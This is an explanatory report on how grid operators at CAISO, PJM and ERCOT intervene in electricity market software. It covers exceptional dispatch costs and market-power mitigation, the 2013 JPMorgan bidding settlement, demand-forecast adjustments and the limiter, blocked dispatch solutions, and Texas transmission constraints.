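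The monthly cost of exceptional dispatch does not closely follow its volume. CAISO's uplift payments for exceptional dispatch were $1.1 million in November 2025, or about $11 per megawatt-hour (MWh). CAISO reported that they rose to $3.8 million in December, about $24 per MWh, and fell to $2.1 million in January with almost no change in volume. They were $6.5 million in March 2026 and $4.3 million in April, roughly $50 per MWh in both months. The March payments alone were more than three quarters of the monitor's estimate for all of 2025, although CAISO and its monitor may not count exactly the same payments.

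### Why an order can create market power

A generator owner who bids far above cost normally risks earning no revenue, because the software may not select the unit. That risk largely disappears when only that unit can meet a need that the software does not model, because an operator then has to order it to run even though the software did not select it. Without mitigation, CAISO pays whatever the owner bid.

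Market power here depends little on the size of the company. A firm with one small power station has market power if that station is the only one that can support the voltage in its area, and may lose it the next day when a transmission line returns to service. FERC similarly held in its March 2013 order that a unit with no market power in the ordinary sense may still be able to command an uncompetitive price under exceptional dispatch, and that the usual studies of market power may not detect this.

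The owner needs a good idea of when the order will come. CAISO's evidence on this came from units that ramp slowly near minimum load. Operators often raised their output in advance to the minimum dispatchable level, where they can ramp fastest. In 2012, ten units received 95% of these orders, averaging two a week between June and mid-August.

FERC concluded that the pattern was regular enough for owners to exploit, and in October 2012 it let CAISO mitigate these orders. J.P. Morgan Ventures Energy Corporation, which controlled several of California's gas plants, asked FERC to reconsider. It argued that CAISO had not studied the competing alternatives and that less than three months of data proved nothing about predictability. FERC had rejected the same kind of mitigation in 2009, but replied that CAISO had now supplied market data and specific scenarios missing then.

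Calpine, another generating company, told FERC that cheaper orders would tempt CAISO to issue more of them, which would hold down market prices and conflict with FERC's policy that exceptional dispatch should be rare. This is a better argument than JPMorgan's, because mitigation does lower the cost of each order without removing the need for it. Calpine wanted the new mitigation to expire after 12 months, but FERC kept it.

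### Which orders CAISO mitigates

The current rules are in CAISO's *Section 39 Market Power Mitigation Procedures* (2026). CAISO mitigates an order if its purpose is one of the following:

- to deal with a transmission limit where there is too little competition to relieve it;
- to move a unit that holds a reserve award, or capacity from residual unit commitment, to a level where that capacity is available;
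- to move a unit to its minimum dispatchable level;
- to respect environmental limits on particular units in the Sacramento Delta that the software does not model.

The operator logs the purpose of an exceptional dispatch, and that entry affects what the unit earns. Commitment orders get no additional mitigation because the units' start-up and minimum-load bids are already capped at 25% above estimated cost.

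Out-of-sequence energy subject to mitigation rose by about 175% in 2025, while the unmitigated part halved. Given the overall rise of 116%, this implies that the mitigated share grew from about three quarters in 2024 to more than nine tenths in 2025. That share is higher than expected from the list of purposes, given that most of the growth came from tests. This is probably because CAISO pays for test energy at the mitigated rate, the higher of the default energy bid and the locational price.

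Units without a capacity contract can avoid some of the effect. CAISO may offer such a unit a temporary capacity payment when it orders the unit to run. If the owner declines and has made no offer in CAISO's capacity solicitation, the unit can earn supplemental revenues instead, which let it keep the difference between its bid and its default energy bid. In the example of the 100 MWh order, that difference is $1,500. Total supplemental revenues over 30 days cannot exceed what the capacity payment would have been.

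In its control-room procedure, CAISO estimates that a unit bidding $1,000 per MWh can reach this cap in about seven to ten hours. It also advises staff to assume that such a unit will raise its bid in the next hour if it can. An operator choosing between two units therefore cannot rely on the bids shown on screen. CAISO suggests that units receiving supplemental revenues are generally good value only if they are small or will mostly run near minimum load.

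### The JPMorgan settlement

In July 2013 JPMorgan's subsidiary agreed to pay a $285 million civil penalty and give up $125 million in alleged unjust profits. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) covers 12 bidding strategies the company used in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012. The company admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied that it had broken the rules.

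Exceptional dispatch was central to three of the 12 strategies in FERC's order, and the largest sums came from awards that the market software made by itself. The order therefore does not support a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, which describes the essence of the scheme as inducing exceptional dispatches that would qualify for make-whole payments.

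JPMorgan's first strategy used two old gas units in Huntington Beach that cost more to run than the market price, which averaged $30 to $35 per MWh. The tariff then allowed minimum-load bids of up to twice estimated cost, and JPMorgan bid the maximum, equal to about $90 per MWh. For energy above minimum load it bid minus $30 per MWh, offering to pay CAISO to take the power. The strategy required no operator order, because the combined bid was low enough for the day-ahead software to accept. In real time JPMorgan bid to buy back the energy above minimum load, and the units often ran at minimum load while collecting bid cost recovery. Over six months the units earned $21.9 million from the market and $34.6 million in bid cost recovery, against $29.5 million in fuel and other operating costs.

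The three strategies that did depend on operators were simpler:

- In April 2011, JPMorgan won reserve awards by bidding $1 per MWh, then bid $999 for real-time energy. The software moved the units down to minimum load, where they could not provide the reserves. Operators ordered them back up, and CAISO paid $999.
- In 2012, after receiving notice that CAISO planned to order a unit to run, JPMorgan raised the unit's bid from less than $50 to $1,000 for the hours concerned.
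- Also in 2012, it bid so high in both the day-ahead and real-time markets that the software would be expected to pass over its units, which left them available for operators' orders at $1,000.

Between April 1 and June 18, 2011, JPMorgan received about $6 million from exceptional dispatches and $26 million in bid cost recovery. Exceptional dispatch may have mattered more in 2012. The settlement required the company to drop its claims for further payment for exceptional dispatch orders from April 12 of that year onwards. FERC had already dismissed the company's complaint about CAISO's mitigation of orders issued between April and June 2012. FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing* (2013), issued on February 27, upheld the dismissal.

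The settlement also weakens JPMorgan's argument that owners could not predict these orders. In 2012, JPMorgan raised a unit's bid to $1,000 after CAISO had told it that an order was coming, so it did not need to predict the order. FERC stated in the settlement order that JPMorgan's bidding had prompted the 2012 tariff change that the company was contesting.

In October 2010, JPMorgan changed the bids for a Michigan gas plant so that the software of MISO, the Midwest grid operator, would keep the plant running for 16 more hours at very high prices. The plan would have brought in about $2.5 million in make-whole payments for $123,000 worth of gas, but it failed because a MISO operator intervened manually.

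### Manual dispatch in the Western Energy Imbalance Market

CAISO also runs the Western Energy Imbalance Market, a real-time market that covers other grid areas across the western United States. Operators in those areas sometimes need to give orders outside the market too, for much the same reasons. These orders are called manual dispatches. Only the organisation responsible for each area, not CAISO, can issue them, and it may also give them to power stations that do not take part in the market.

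Manual dispatches do not set prices either, but the payment rule is different. The market pays the market price for the energy, as it does when a unit produces without an instruction. The unit in the earlier example would receive $4,000 for its 100 MWh, whether it had bid $75 or $1,000. In CAISO's own area, it would earn $7,500 for the same order without mitigation and $6,000 with it.

According to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring, this eliminates the opportunity to exercise market power through such orders. It also means that a unit with costs of $60 per MWh loses $2,000 on the order unless it has other income. The loss is easier to accept where the utility giving the order also owns the power station, but an independent owner in California would have good reason to object.

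The monitor reports how manual dispatch energy in each region changed between 2024 and 2025.

| Region | Participating units ordered up | Non-participating units ordered up | Participating units ordered down | All manual dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California outside CAISO's area | −18% | None | +77% | +24% |
| Desert Southwest | −9% | −78% | −6% | +3% |
| Intermountain West | −34% | −76% | −27% | −10% |
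| Pacific Northwest | −78% | −28% | +95% | −7% |

Orders to produce more fell in every region. The total still rose in the Desert Southwest, although all three listed categories fell, so operators there must have made more use of orders reducing the output of non-participating units. Some of the percentages make the changes look larger than they are, particularly in California and the Intermountain West, where the monitor notes that the volumes are small.

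## Changing the demand forecast that the software uses

With imbalance conformance, operators change the demand forecast instead of giving orders to specific power stations. Buyers cannot bid in CAISO's real-time market, so the software schedules supply to meet the forecast and any exports. If an operator adds 500 MW to the forecast, the software looks for the cheapest 500 MW of extra supply.

### How added demand starts a unit

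In the three-unit market, A and B can together supply 800 MW at a lower cost than C, so the software leaves C off when demand is 700 MW. Suppose an operator expects a difficult evening and adds 150 MW to the forecast in a run early enough to start C. The software then has to start C to meet the 850 MW forecast, and C runs at its minimum load of 100 MW. The operator removes the 150 MW before the five-minute run because customers are still using only 700 MW.

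| For one hour | Original forecast | With 150 MW added | After the operator removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | 700 MW | 850 MW | 700 MW |
| Output of A | 500 MW | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Output of B | 200 MW | 250 MW | 100 MW |
| Output of C | 0 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Spare capacity on B | 100 MW | 50 MW | 200 MW |

The last column shows the same dispatch as when an operator ordered C to start. Production cost is again $5,000 higher, and C needs a make-whole payment of $5,000. In return, the operator has twice as much spare capacity on B, plus whatever C can produce above its minimum.

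The log entry for a direct order gives the unit's name, the reason and an instruction code. When the operator changes the forecast instead, the log shows the 150 MW and a reason, and C's start looks like an ordinary least-cost decision by the software. To prove that the operator's change started C, an analyst would have to rerun the software without the 150 MW.

Operators have good reasons to prefer changing the forecast to dispatching generators by hand. CAISO's *Tariff Amendment to Enhance Detail on Load Forecast Conformance* (2018) explains that the software spreads the added demand across the network and then finds the cheapest dispatch that limits congestion. An operator choosing one unit by hand cannot do that. NV Energy, a Nevada utility, said in the proceeding that led to FERC's *Order on Tariff Revisions* (2019) that if the forecast is wrong, the software may move other generators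 in the opposite direction to a manual order.

Changing the demand forecast is poorly suited to local problems such as voltage, because the software may meet the added demand with a generating unit hundreds of miles away.

### What operators are correcting for

Many of these adjustments have little to do with customers' demand. Suppose a 200 MW power station fails and nobody has yet entered the outage in CAISO's outage system. The software still counts the station's output as available supply, and the quickest correction is to add 200 MW to the demand forecast. Operators also adjust the forecast when wind or solar plants miss their predicted output, when a new plant produces test energy, when the weather changes quickly, or when a pumped-storage plant departs from its day-ahead schedule.

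Several of these problems can occur at once, and CAISO said that operators have no practical way to tell the software about each one separately, so they combine them into a single number. They also log only the main reason for each adjustment, although others may have contributed. In 2017 most entries were for deviations in load or in the output of power stations, a category too broad to show what went wrong.

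CAISO calls operators' changes to the demand forecast "coarse" because operators estimate the total correction and usually enter it all at once, even if the system needs it gradually. They also tend to leave an adjustment in place. In 2017, active adjustments in the five-minute market were the same as in the previous interval about 80% of the time.

### How much CAISO adjusts the forecast

The largest adjustments come in the morning and evening, when solar output is changing fastest and other plants must compensate. According to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring, CAISO operators in 2025 added an average of about 1,400 MW to the 15-minute market's forecast for 18:00 to 19:00, and about 430 MW to the five-minute market's.

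| Largest average adjustment in any hour | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Morning, hour-ahead and 15-minute markets | About 70 MW | About 770 MW |
| Evening, hour-ahead and 15-minute markets | About 1,800 MW | About 1,400 MW |
| Five-minute market | Similar to 2025 | About 430 MW |

The gap between 1,400 and 430 MW follows the pattern of the three-unit example. The 15-minute run can switch on quick-starting units, so a high forecast there brings more capacity online. A lower adjustment in the five-minute run then leaves part of that capacity unused and ready to ramp. The monitor lists creating spare ramping capacity as one purpose of imbalance conformance, along with correcting model errors.

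Operators began making large morning and evening adjustments in the hour-ahead and 15-minute markets in 2017, and the size of these adjustments has varied since. In 2025, evening adjustments fell by about 400 MW, while morning adjustments rose to eleven times their 2024 level. The monitor gives no reason for the morning increase.

Operators made some of the biggest adjustments in response to unusual events. Most of the midday adjustments of 2,500 MW or more occurred on March 14 and 15, 2025, when solar output was unusually low and power stations deviated from their schedules, possibly because of the weather. Most of the extreme evening adjustments came during a record heat wave in late May. Ignoring conditions like these would be a serious risk. The average evening adjustment of 1,400 MW is harder to explain by unusual events, because a few exceptional days cannot produce a yearly average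 that high.

The monitor calls CAISO an outlier among western areas for the size and frequency of its adjustments in the 15-minute market. All areas in the Western Energy Imbalance Market make larger adjustments in the five-minute market than in the 15-minute market, except CAISO and the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Pacific Northwest's grid.

Operators in other areas sometimes adjusted the forecast as often as CAISO's did, or more often. From April to June 2018, CAISO's operators adjusted it in 53% of 15-minute intervals, while those in one other area did so in 88%. In the five-minute market, CAISO's figure was 73%, and the other areas ranged from 27% to 74%.

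Operators at PJM and MISO can change their forecasts too. Every independent system operator lets its staff adjust the inputs and outputs of its market software, according to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring. But the monthly reports under Order No. 844 leave these changes out, so they can't be used to compare PJM and MISO with CAISO in this respect.

### The price gap between the two markets

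Higher forecast demand pushes the software towards more expensive supply. CAISO's operators add more to the forecast in the 15-minute market than in the five-minute market, and the monitor names this as one reason evening prices tend to be higher in the 15-minute market. Between 19:00 and 20:00, the most expensive hour of the day in 2025, the average price was $53 per MWh in the 15-minute market and $50 in the five-minute market.

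The gap affects what power stations earn, because CAISO settles the five-minute market on changes from the 15-minute schedule. Suppose a battery's owner sells an extra 100 MWh in the 15-minute market at $53/MWh because an operator has raised the forecast. The five-minute run uses a lower forecast and doesn't schedule that energy, so the owner buys it back at $50/MWh and keeps $300 without delivering it.

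Over the whole year, however, the two markets had the same average price in CAISO's area, about $38 per MWh, because price differences at other times offset the evening gap. Between midnight and 01:00, for instance, the energy component of the price averaged $43 in the 15-minute market and $46 in the five-minute market. The adjustments therefore seem to affect who earns money in the evening more than they affect the average price of real-time power.

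### How the limiter works

A coarse adjustment can also create a shortage that exists only in the software. In CAISO's example, an operator has 30 minutes under the reliability standard to correct a 500 MW imbalance, but enters all 500 MW at once because that is quickest. The software then tries to find 500 MW within five minutes, which may be faster than power stations can ramp.

When supply cannot meet the forecast, the software relaxes the power balance constraint and sets the energy price at a penalty of $1,000 per MWh, which can rise to $2,000 in some conditions. That price is meant to signal scarcity, but in this example it would be misleading because the system does not need all 500 MW yet.

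In 2012 CAISO introduced an automatic limiter to prevent this. It works in four steps:

1. The operator enters an adjustment, and the software tries to meet the new forecast.
2. If supply falls short, the software records the size of the shortage.
3. The limiter tests whether the operator's adjustment explains the shortage.
4. If it does, the limiter cuts the adjustment to what power stations can deliver, and the highest accepted bid sets the price. If not, the penalty price applies.

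The original test triggered the limiter whenever the total adjustment in an interval was larger than the shortage. This was too crude, because operators often leave an adjustment in place for hours. If a power station failed long after an operator had entered a 500 MW adjustment, the limiter would still act as if the adjustment had caused the shortage.

The revised test looks at changes from one interval to the next. Let sᵢ be the shortage in interval i and aᵢ the operator's adjustment, both in MW. The software calculates

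Cᵢ = (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁) − (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + max(0, Cᵢ₋₁)

and the limiter acts if Cᵢ is below zero. The last term carries forward a shortage that the operator did not cause. C returns to zero whenever there is no shortage.

Suppose actual demand is flat and an operator adds 500 MW to the demand forecast. Power stations can increase output by 300 MW in the first interval, a total of 450 MW by the second, and the full 500 MW by the third. In the fourth interval a power station fails, causing an 80 MW shortage that lasts into the fifth.

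| Interval | Adjustment | Shortage | Original test | Revised test | Price under revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 MW | 200 MW | 200 − 500 = −300 | 200 − 500 = −300 | Highest accepted bid |
| 2 | 500 MW | 50 MW | 50 − 500 = −450 | (50 − 200) − 0 = −150 | Highest accepted bid |
| 3 | 500 MW | 0 MW | Not needed | Not needed | Normal market price |
| 4 | 500 MW | 80 MW | 80 − 500 = −420 | 80 − 0 = 80 | $1,000 per MWh |
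| 5 | 500 MW | 80 MW | 80 − 500 = −420 | 0 − 0 + 80 = 80 | $1,000 per MWh |

Both tests give the same result while the operator's adjustment is causing the shortage. Once the power station fails, the shortage is real, and the price reflects it only under the revised test.

The original test could also fail to trigger the limiter when it should. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring described an adjustment that moves from −500 MW to 50 MW during a shortage of 75 MW. The original limiter would not act, because 50 is less than 75. But the operator has just raised the forecast by 550 MW, which is more than enough to explain the shortage, and the revised test takes that increase into account.

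### Did the limiter hide real shortages?

NRG, the power station owner, and Powerex, the trading arm of the Canadian utility BC Hydro, objected to the limiter before FERC. They argued that operators raise the forecast because they believe the system needs more supply, and that if the higher forecast reveals a shortage, the price should reflect it. NRG added that FERC's Order No. 825 requires shortage pricing regardless of a shortage's cause or duration.

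In February 2019 FERC approved the revised limiter, reasoning that Order No. 825 does not apply where a coarse adjustment indicates a shortage that does not exist. This is persuasive for an operator who enters 500 MW early to save time, but less so for one who needs the full amount immediately, because the formula cannot distinguish their intentions when the adjustment and the shortage are the same.

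Data from other western areas suggest that the original limiter hid many real shortages. Westendorf's 2019 paper for CAISO's market monitor, *EIM power balance constraint relaxation and imbalance conformance limiter*, examined 2018 prices. In the five-minute market, 81% of supply shortages in those areas came in hours when the area had failed a test of its ramping capacity. Failing the test restricts an area's imports, so these shortages had an obvious cause besides the operator's adjustment. The original limiter still acted in 62% of these shortages, while the revised one would have acted in 5%.

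The effect on average five-minute prices in 2018 would have varied greatly by area:

| Area | Average price with original limiter | Estimated price with revised limiter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona Public Service | $34.66 per MWh | $39.33 per MWh | 13% |
| NV Energy | $35.30 per MWh | $37.91 per MWh | 7% |
| CAISO | $39.05 per MWh | $39.10 per MWh | Less than 1% |

CAISO's price would hardly have changed because its highest accepted bid was usually already close to the penalty. When the limiter acted there for a shortage, the resulting price was still above $900 in more than 95% of cases.

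NRG cited a much larger estimate from CAISO's Market Surveillance Committee, an outside advisory panel, which had found that the limiter lowered real-time prices by about $5 per MWh over three months in 2016. The figures are not directly comparable, because Westendorf compared two versions of the limiter, while the committee estimated the effect of having one at all, and in a different year. However, CAISO's monitor told FERC that in 2018 conditions the price in CAISO would often have been very similar with or without the limiter.

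CAISO said in 2018 that it intended to disable the limiter in about two years, once operators had better tools. Powerex asked FERC to make this a condition, but FERC declined. The limiter appears to have still been in use in 2025, since the monitor's count of shortages for that year excludes those the limiter resolved.

### Raising the forecast a day ahead

Operators can also raise the forecast in CAISO's residual unit commitment, the run that follows the day-ahead market. They do this to cover uncertainty in net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. In 2025, net load in the 15-minute market ranged from 7,600 MW below the day-ahead forecast to 6,500 MW above it.

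CAISO uses a statistical model to estimate how much extra capacity it needs, and chooses which percentile of the estimates to use based on conditions. A 97.5th percentile target should cover all but the worst 2.5% of outcomes. CAISO's procedure calls for the 50th percentile when uncertainty is moderate, and allows the 75th or 97.5th for high demand, uncertain forecasts or extreme conditions. On quiet days, CAISO can use the 25th percentile or make no adjustment.

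In 2025, CAISO made no adjustment on 52% of days. It used the 50th percentile on 33%, the 75th on 11% and the 97.5th on 4%. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring did not have data on the daily choices, so it estimated them from the size of the adjustments.

| Target | Hours adjusted in the day | Share of days | Average increase in those hours | Share of intervals covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
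| 50th percentile | About 6 | 13% | 1,538 MW | 81% |
| 50th percentile | About 16 | 19% | 1,052 MW | 79% |
| 75th percentile | About 16 | 11% | 1,558 MW | 89% |
| 97.5th percentile | About 16 | 4% | 2,732 MW | 98% |

These estimates look sound, because the increases in the table average about 380 MW across all hours of the year, close to the 370 MW that the monitor reports separately for operator adjustments.

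The 50th percentile target should cover half of all outcomes, but it covered about 80%. One reason is that the model predicts the largest error in each hour, while the monitor checks all four 15-minute intervals. In the monitor's simulation, the target averaged about 700 MW over all hours. The true midpoint of the errors was about −150 MW, so net load was usually slightly below the day-ahead forecast. CAISO was therefore buying considerably more protection than a true 50th percentile target would provide, even on days of moderate uncertainty.

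Operators' adjustments in this run fell by 43% in 2025, from an average of 656 MW to 370 MW. Bid cost recovery associated with residual unit commitment nevertheless rose by 72%, to $47.4 million. Much of this increase was probably due to virtual supply, which doubled to an average of 840 MW and which the software has to replace with physical capacity. In May 2026, CAISO introduced imbalance reserves, a market product meant to cover the uncertainty that operators were adjusting for.

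### Are routine adjustments justified?

Nobody in the 2019 proceeding wanted to stop operators from changing the forecast. FERC accepted CAISO's argument that changing the forecast before the software runs is better than issuing manual orders afterwards, and said that changing the forecast reduces uplift. It does when the added demand raises the market price enough to cover the costs of the units that respond, but this doesn't always happen. The software started unit C, for example, and C still needed $5,000 in uplift.

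Critics have focused on adjustments that recur at the same time of day. Powerex told FERC that persistent adjustments might be hiding faults in the market's design, and asked CAISO to hold a process to find the causes. CAISO's monitor also recommended reducing the need for adjustments, particularly in the very predictable ramping pattern. CAISO replied that it was already improving its forecasts and market design, and was building one tool to suggest suitable adjustments and another to show operators how much ramping capacity was available. It did not think it should have to run a separate process for each reason operators make adjustments.

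The 2025 figures mostly support the critics. Operators may be right to want an extra 1,400 MW on a typical evening, since forecasts are uncertain and running short could mean cutting off customers. But because the need arises most evenings, CAISO can measure it in advance and build it into the market, where suppliers could compete to meet it. An operator's estimate also gives suppliers no clear price for providing that flexibility.

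CAISO's presentation *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (January 2026) credits better market processes with reducing the use of these adjustments and lowering costs. The evening figures for 2025 fit that explanation, but the morning increase from 70 to 770 MW does not.

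## Approving, blocking and cancelling the software's instructions

An operator can stop the software's result from taking effect, rather than changing the demand forecast before the software runs. In CAISO's real-time market, an operator can block a single commitment instruction, such as an order for one unit to shut down, or a whole five-minute solution, including its prices.

The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring counts blocked commitment instructions separately from blocked five-minute intervals. In 2025, blocked commitment instructions rose by 12% and blocked intervals by 33%, although CAISO had made it a priority to reduce its market adjustments.

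### Why operators block commitments

The monitor gives three causes:

- Bad data: the software relies on telemetry, the live measurements from power stations and the network. If a measurement is wrong, the software may try to start or stop a unit for no good reason.
- Missing unit characteristics: the market model leaves out some of the ways in which particular units operate, so an instruction may not suit the unit.
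- Failures between information systems: the real-time market depends on many connected systems and processes, and a fault in one of them can produce an instruction that does not fit actual conditions.

The monitor gives pumped-storage plants as an example of plants with characteristics missing from the software's model. These plants use power to pump water uphill and generate power when it flows back down, and CAISO's software has trouble dispatching them. An operator can block the instruction, use exceptional dispatch to switch the plant between pumping and generating, or adjust the demand forecast. Each response is counted separately, so one gap in the model can raise all three counts.

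The monitor reports blocked commitments by type of instruction, not by cause, so the 12% increase could come from worse data, new plants that the model represents badly, or operators reviewing instructions more strictly.

### Most blocked commitments are shut-downs

About 63% of the commitment instructions that CAISO's operators blocked in 2025 were orders to shut down, and blocking such an order keeps the unit running. In the three-unit market, suppose C is already on and the software instructs it to shut down because B is cheaper. If an operator blocks the order, production cost is $5,000 an hour higher than if C had shut down, the same increase as when an operator starts C by hand.

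Caution probably explains why most of the instructions that operators block or cancel are shut-downs. A slow unit that is wrongly allowed to shut down may take hours to bring back, while one that is wrongly kept on just uses some extra fuel until a later run of the software stops it.

Shut-downs made up a higher share of blocked commitments in 2024, at 76%. If the 2024 total is set at 100, the 2025 total was 112. Blocked shut-downs fell from 76 to about 71 on this scale, so the increase came entirely from blocked start-ups and transitions, which rose from 24 to about 41. A transition moves a gas plant from one operating configuration to another.

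The monitor also reports blocked commitments in the rest of the western real-time market:

| Area | Change in blocked commitments, 2024 to 2025 | Most common type in 2025 | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO | +12% | Shut-down | 76% | 63% |
| California outside CAISO's area | +13% | Shut-down | 50% | 44% |
| Desert Southwest | −17% | Transition | 59% | 51% |
| Intermountain West | +40% | Shut-down | 52% | 54% |
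| Pacific Northwest | +75% | Transition | 100% | 83% |

The 75% rise in blocked commitments in the Pacific Northwest is the largest percentage increase but may be the least important. All of the region's blocked commitments in 2024 were transitions, which suggests that there were few of them and that a handful more could produce a rise that large.

These figures are not reliably comparable with those in older annual reports. The monitor found a miscalculation in its earlier method and warned that the counts it had already published may have been too high. An apparent fall from an older count to the corrected 2025 count could therefore be due to the correction.

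### Blocking a whole five-minute solution

CAISO began blocking five-minute solutions in 2011. Until then, prices and instructions could reach the market even when CAISO staff knew they were wrong, which worried both staff and market participants. Power stations that followed such instructions would often have made grid problems worse, because the model did not include those problems.

Suppose faulty forecast data shows demand of 850 MW in the three-unit market when actual demand is 700 MW. C is off, so only A and B can supply power, up to 800 MW in total. The software orders B up to its full 300 MW and still calculates a shortage of 50 MW, which sets the price at CAISO's penalty of $1,000 per MWh instead of $40. If this solution is issued, B starts to produce 100 MW more than needed, and buyers overpay by about $56,000 for five minutes of power.

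CAISO can correct a wrong price afterwards, but it cannot take back power B has already produced. Blocking the solution prevents both errors, and the monitor notes that it has often made a later price correction unnecessary. Operators may also block a solution because telemetry or information about scheduled imports and exports is wrong.

The monitor gives a 50% fall in load from one interval to the next as an example of a result that the software can block automatically. A check with that threshold would miss the error in the three-unit market, where demand appears to rise by 21%, and the operator would have to catch it.

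Operators block very few solutions. The scale on the monitor's chart of blocked intervals per quarter for 2023 to 2025 ends at 90. A quarter contains about 26,000 five-minute intervals, so operators blocked at most about 0.35% of them in any quarter.

### Choosing a case at PJM

PJM's real-time software can solve several cases for the same interval, each with a different assumption about demand. A dispatcher chooses which one to approve, even when nothing has gone wrong. PJM sends out the instructions from the approved case and bases its prices on it.

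Small differences between cases can have a large effect on the price. In the three-unit market, a case with demand of 490 MW needs only A and gives a price of $20 per MWh, while a case with 510 MW also needs B and gives a price of $40. A dispatcher who chooses the second case because demand seems to be rising changes the price for every buyer without rejecting anything the software produced.

With no single default to compare the choice with, PJM has no clear equivalent of CAISO's count of blocked solutions.

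### Manual overrides in Texas

ERCOT's dispatch software can move a unit only between a lower and an upper dispatch limit, which normally reflect what the unit can reach in the time available. In a manual override, an operator replaces one of these limits.

ERCOT (2026) lists no manual overrides in its monthly operations report for December 2025. The reports for August and September 2025 and for January, February and April 2026 list none either.

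| Month | Manual overrides | Most frequently activated constraint | Days active |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | None | Vealmoor to Koch Tap line | 31 |
| September 2025 | None | Hamilton area limit | 30 |
| December 2025 | None | Panhandle limit | 28 |
| January 2026 | None | Coffee to Blackburn line | 26 |
| February 2026 | None | Nelson Sharpe to Rio Hondo limit and Uvalde limit | 24 each |
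| April 2026 | None | Nelson Sharpe to Rio Hondo limit | 26 |

ERCOT recorded no manual override in January 2026, even though it declared a transmission emergency on the evening of January 25 after it lost generation and had problems with lines around San Antonio and Houston. It did not have to cut off any customers.

### How operators activate constraints

ERCOT's operators instead activate constraints in the dispatch software, as the last two columns of the table indicate. ERCOT's network analysis tests what would happen if a particular line or unit failed. If the failure would overload another line, an operator can activate a constraint, and the software then finds the cheapest way to keep the flow within its limit. Some constraints cap the total flow across a group of lines, such as those that carry wind power out of the Panhandle.

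In the three-unit market, suppose A is at one end of a line that can safely carry only 450 MW, with B and all the customers at the other end. The operator can lower A's upper limit or activate a constraint on the line.

| For one hour | No action | Operator lowers A's limit | Operator activates the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 500 MW | 450 MW | 450 MW |
| Output of B | 200 MW | 250 MW | 250 MW |
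| Production cost | $18,000 | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| Price where customers are | $40 per MWh | $40 per MWh | $40 per MWh |
| Price at A | $40 per MWh | $40 per MWh | $20 per MWh |
| Market revenue of A | $20,000 | $18,000 | $9,000 |
| Congestion rent | $0 | $0 | $9,000 |

Both actions produce the same dispatch at the same cost, but only the constraint affects the price at A. Another megawatt-hour of demand there would cost $20 to supply, because A has spare capacity that cannot reach the customers. Investors can see from the lower price that A is a poor place for another power station. Congestion rent is the difference that the full line creates between what buyers pay and what power stations receive.

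An activated constraint does not always change the dispatch. A constraint is binding when it holds the flow back, and ERCOT warns that an activated constraint is not necessarily binding and that the flow has not necessarily exceeded its limit. In December 2025 the West Texas limit was active on 22 days but binding on 16. The limit on a line from the South Texas Project nuclear plant was binding on only nine days that month, and ERCOT estimates the congestion rent at $35.5 million.

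When a constraint binds because an operator activated it, the operator has changed the dispatch by changing an input, which counts as an override under the definition used here. ERCOT's heading "Manual Overrides" is much narrower. In April 2026, ERCOT listed nothing under that heading, but its appendix shows more than 150 combinations of a possible failure and an overloaded element for which it had activated a constraint. In June, ERCOT (2026) listed more than 250 such combinations.

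ERCOT also keeps revising its procedure for the transmission security desk. It issued a new version on December 4, 2025, the day before its redesigned real-time market opened, and had revised that version seven times by June 30, 2026.

### Why a low count is hard to interpret

CAISO operators block few solutions, possibly because the software rarely makes serious mistakes. But they also have at most a few minutes to review each solution, so they can spot an absurd price or a sudden jump in output but have little chance of finding an error that looks plausible. They also influence the solution beforehand through load bias, which leaves them less reason to block it.

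A month without manual overrides in Texas may simply mean that the constraints operators gave the software were enough. An operator who is worried about an overloaded line can enter its limit and let the software choose which units to move. Like changing the demand forecast, this is usually better than picking a unit by hand.

People still intervened in the dispatch. In December 2025, ERCOT ordered 18 generator start-ups through its hourly reliability process. In January it cut 19 scheduled transfers over a single direct-current link, mostly because of equipment problems. It also keeps plans for relieving particular overloads, for instance by switching lines, and modified ten of these plans in February.

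Other changes reach the software through its network model. In April 2026, ERCOT made 62 changes to the live model between regular updates. Transmission companies submitted 60 of them, mainly to revise the ratings of their equipment. A lower rating can force the software to reduce the output of a cheap power station, just as an operator's order can, but it is recorded as a correction to the model.

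ERCOT's own changes of this kind mostly concern manual contingencies, which are failure scenarios that staff define by hand. Some of them are expensive. In the first four months of 2026, the constraint with the highest estimated congestion rent protected equipment at Hicks Switch against a manual contingency:

| Constraint | Five-minute runs | Estimated congestion rent | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
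| Hicks Switch, manual contingency | 1,363 | $51.7 million | About $38,000 |
| West Texas limit | 10,007 | $48.0 million | About $4,800 |

Four of the 20 most costly constraints in that period carried a manual label. Together they accounted for about $116 million, or roughly a quarter of the congestion rent from all 20. The label does not prove that any of this money was wasted, because the scenarios may describe real dangers that the standard list had missed. It also does not show whether an operator on shift or an engineer working days earlier wrote the scenario, so some of these cases may not count as overrides.

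The Texas grid had no manual overrides or reliability start-ups in February 2026, but its most expensive constraint that month, on a line near Argyle, north of Dallas, depended on a manual contingency. The constraint was binding on 15 days, and ERCOT put the congestion rent at $9.4 million.

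## Reliability commitments in Texas

ERCOT's operators rarely override a dispatch limit by hand, but they regularly order idle power stations to start through the reliability unit commitment process. Collins (2026), in *Commercial Markets Update*, told ERCOT's board that these orders came to about 5,300 unit-hours in 2025, more than double the 2024 total. A unit-hour is one generating unit committed for one hour.

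### Why owners' decisions can leave a gap

Owners of most generators in Texas decide for themselves whether to start them, a practice known as self-commitment. Other US grid operators schedule much more of their generation through the day-ahead market, according to Potomac Economics' *2024 State of the Market Report*. ERCOT's day-ahead market binds owners only financially. An owner who sells 100 MWh there at $40 per MWh can leave the unit off and buy the energy back at the real-time price. The owner makes $1,000 if that price is $30 and loses $46,000 if it is $500.

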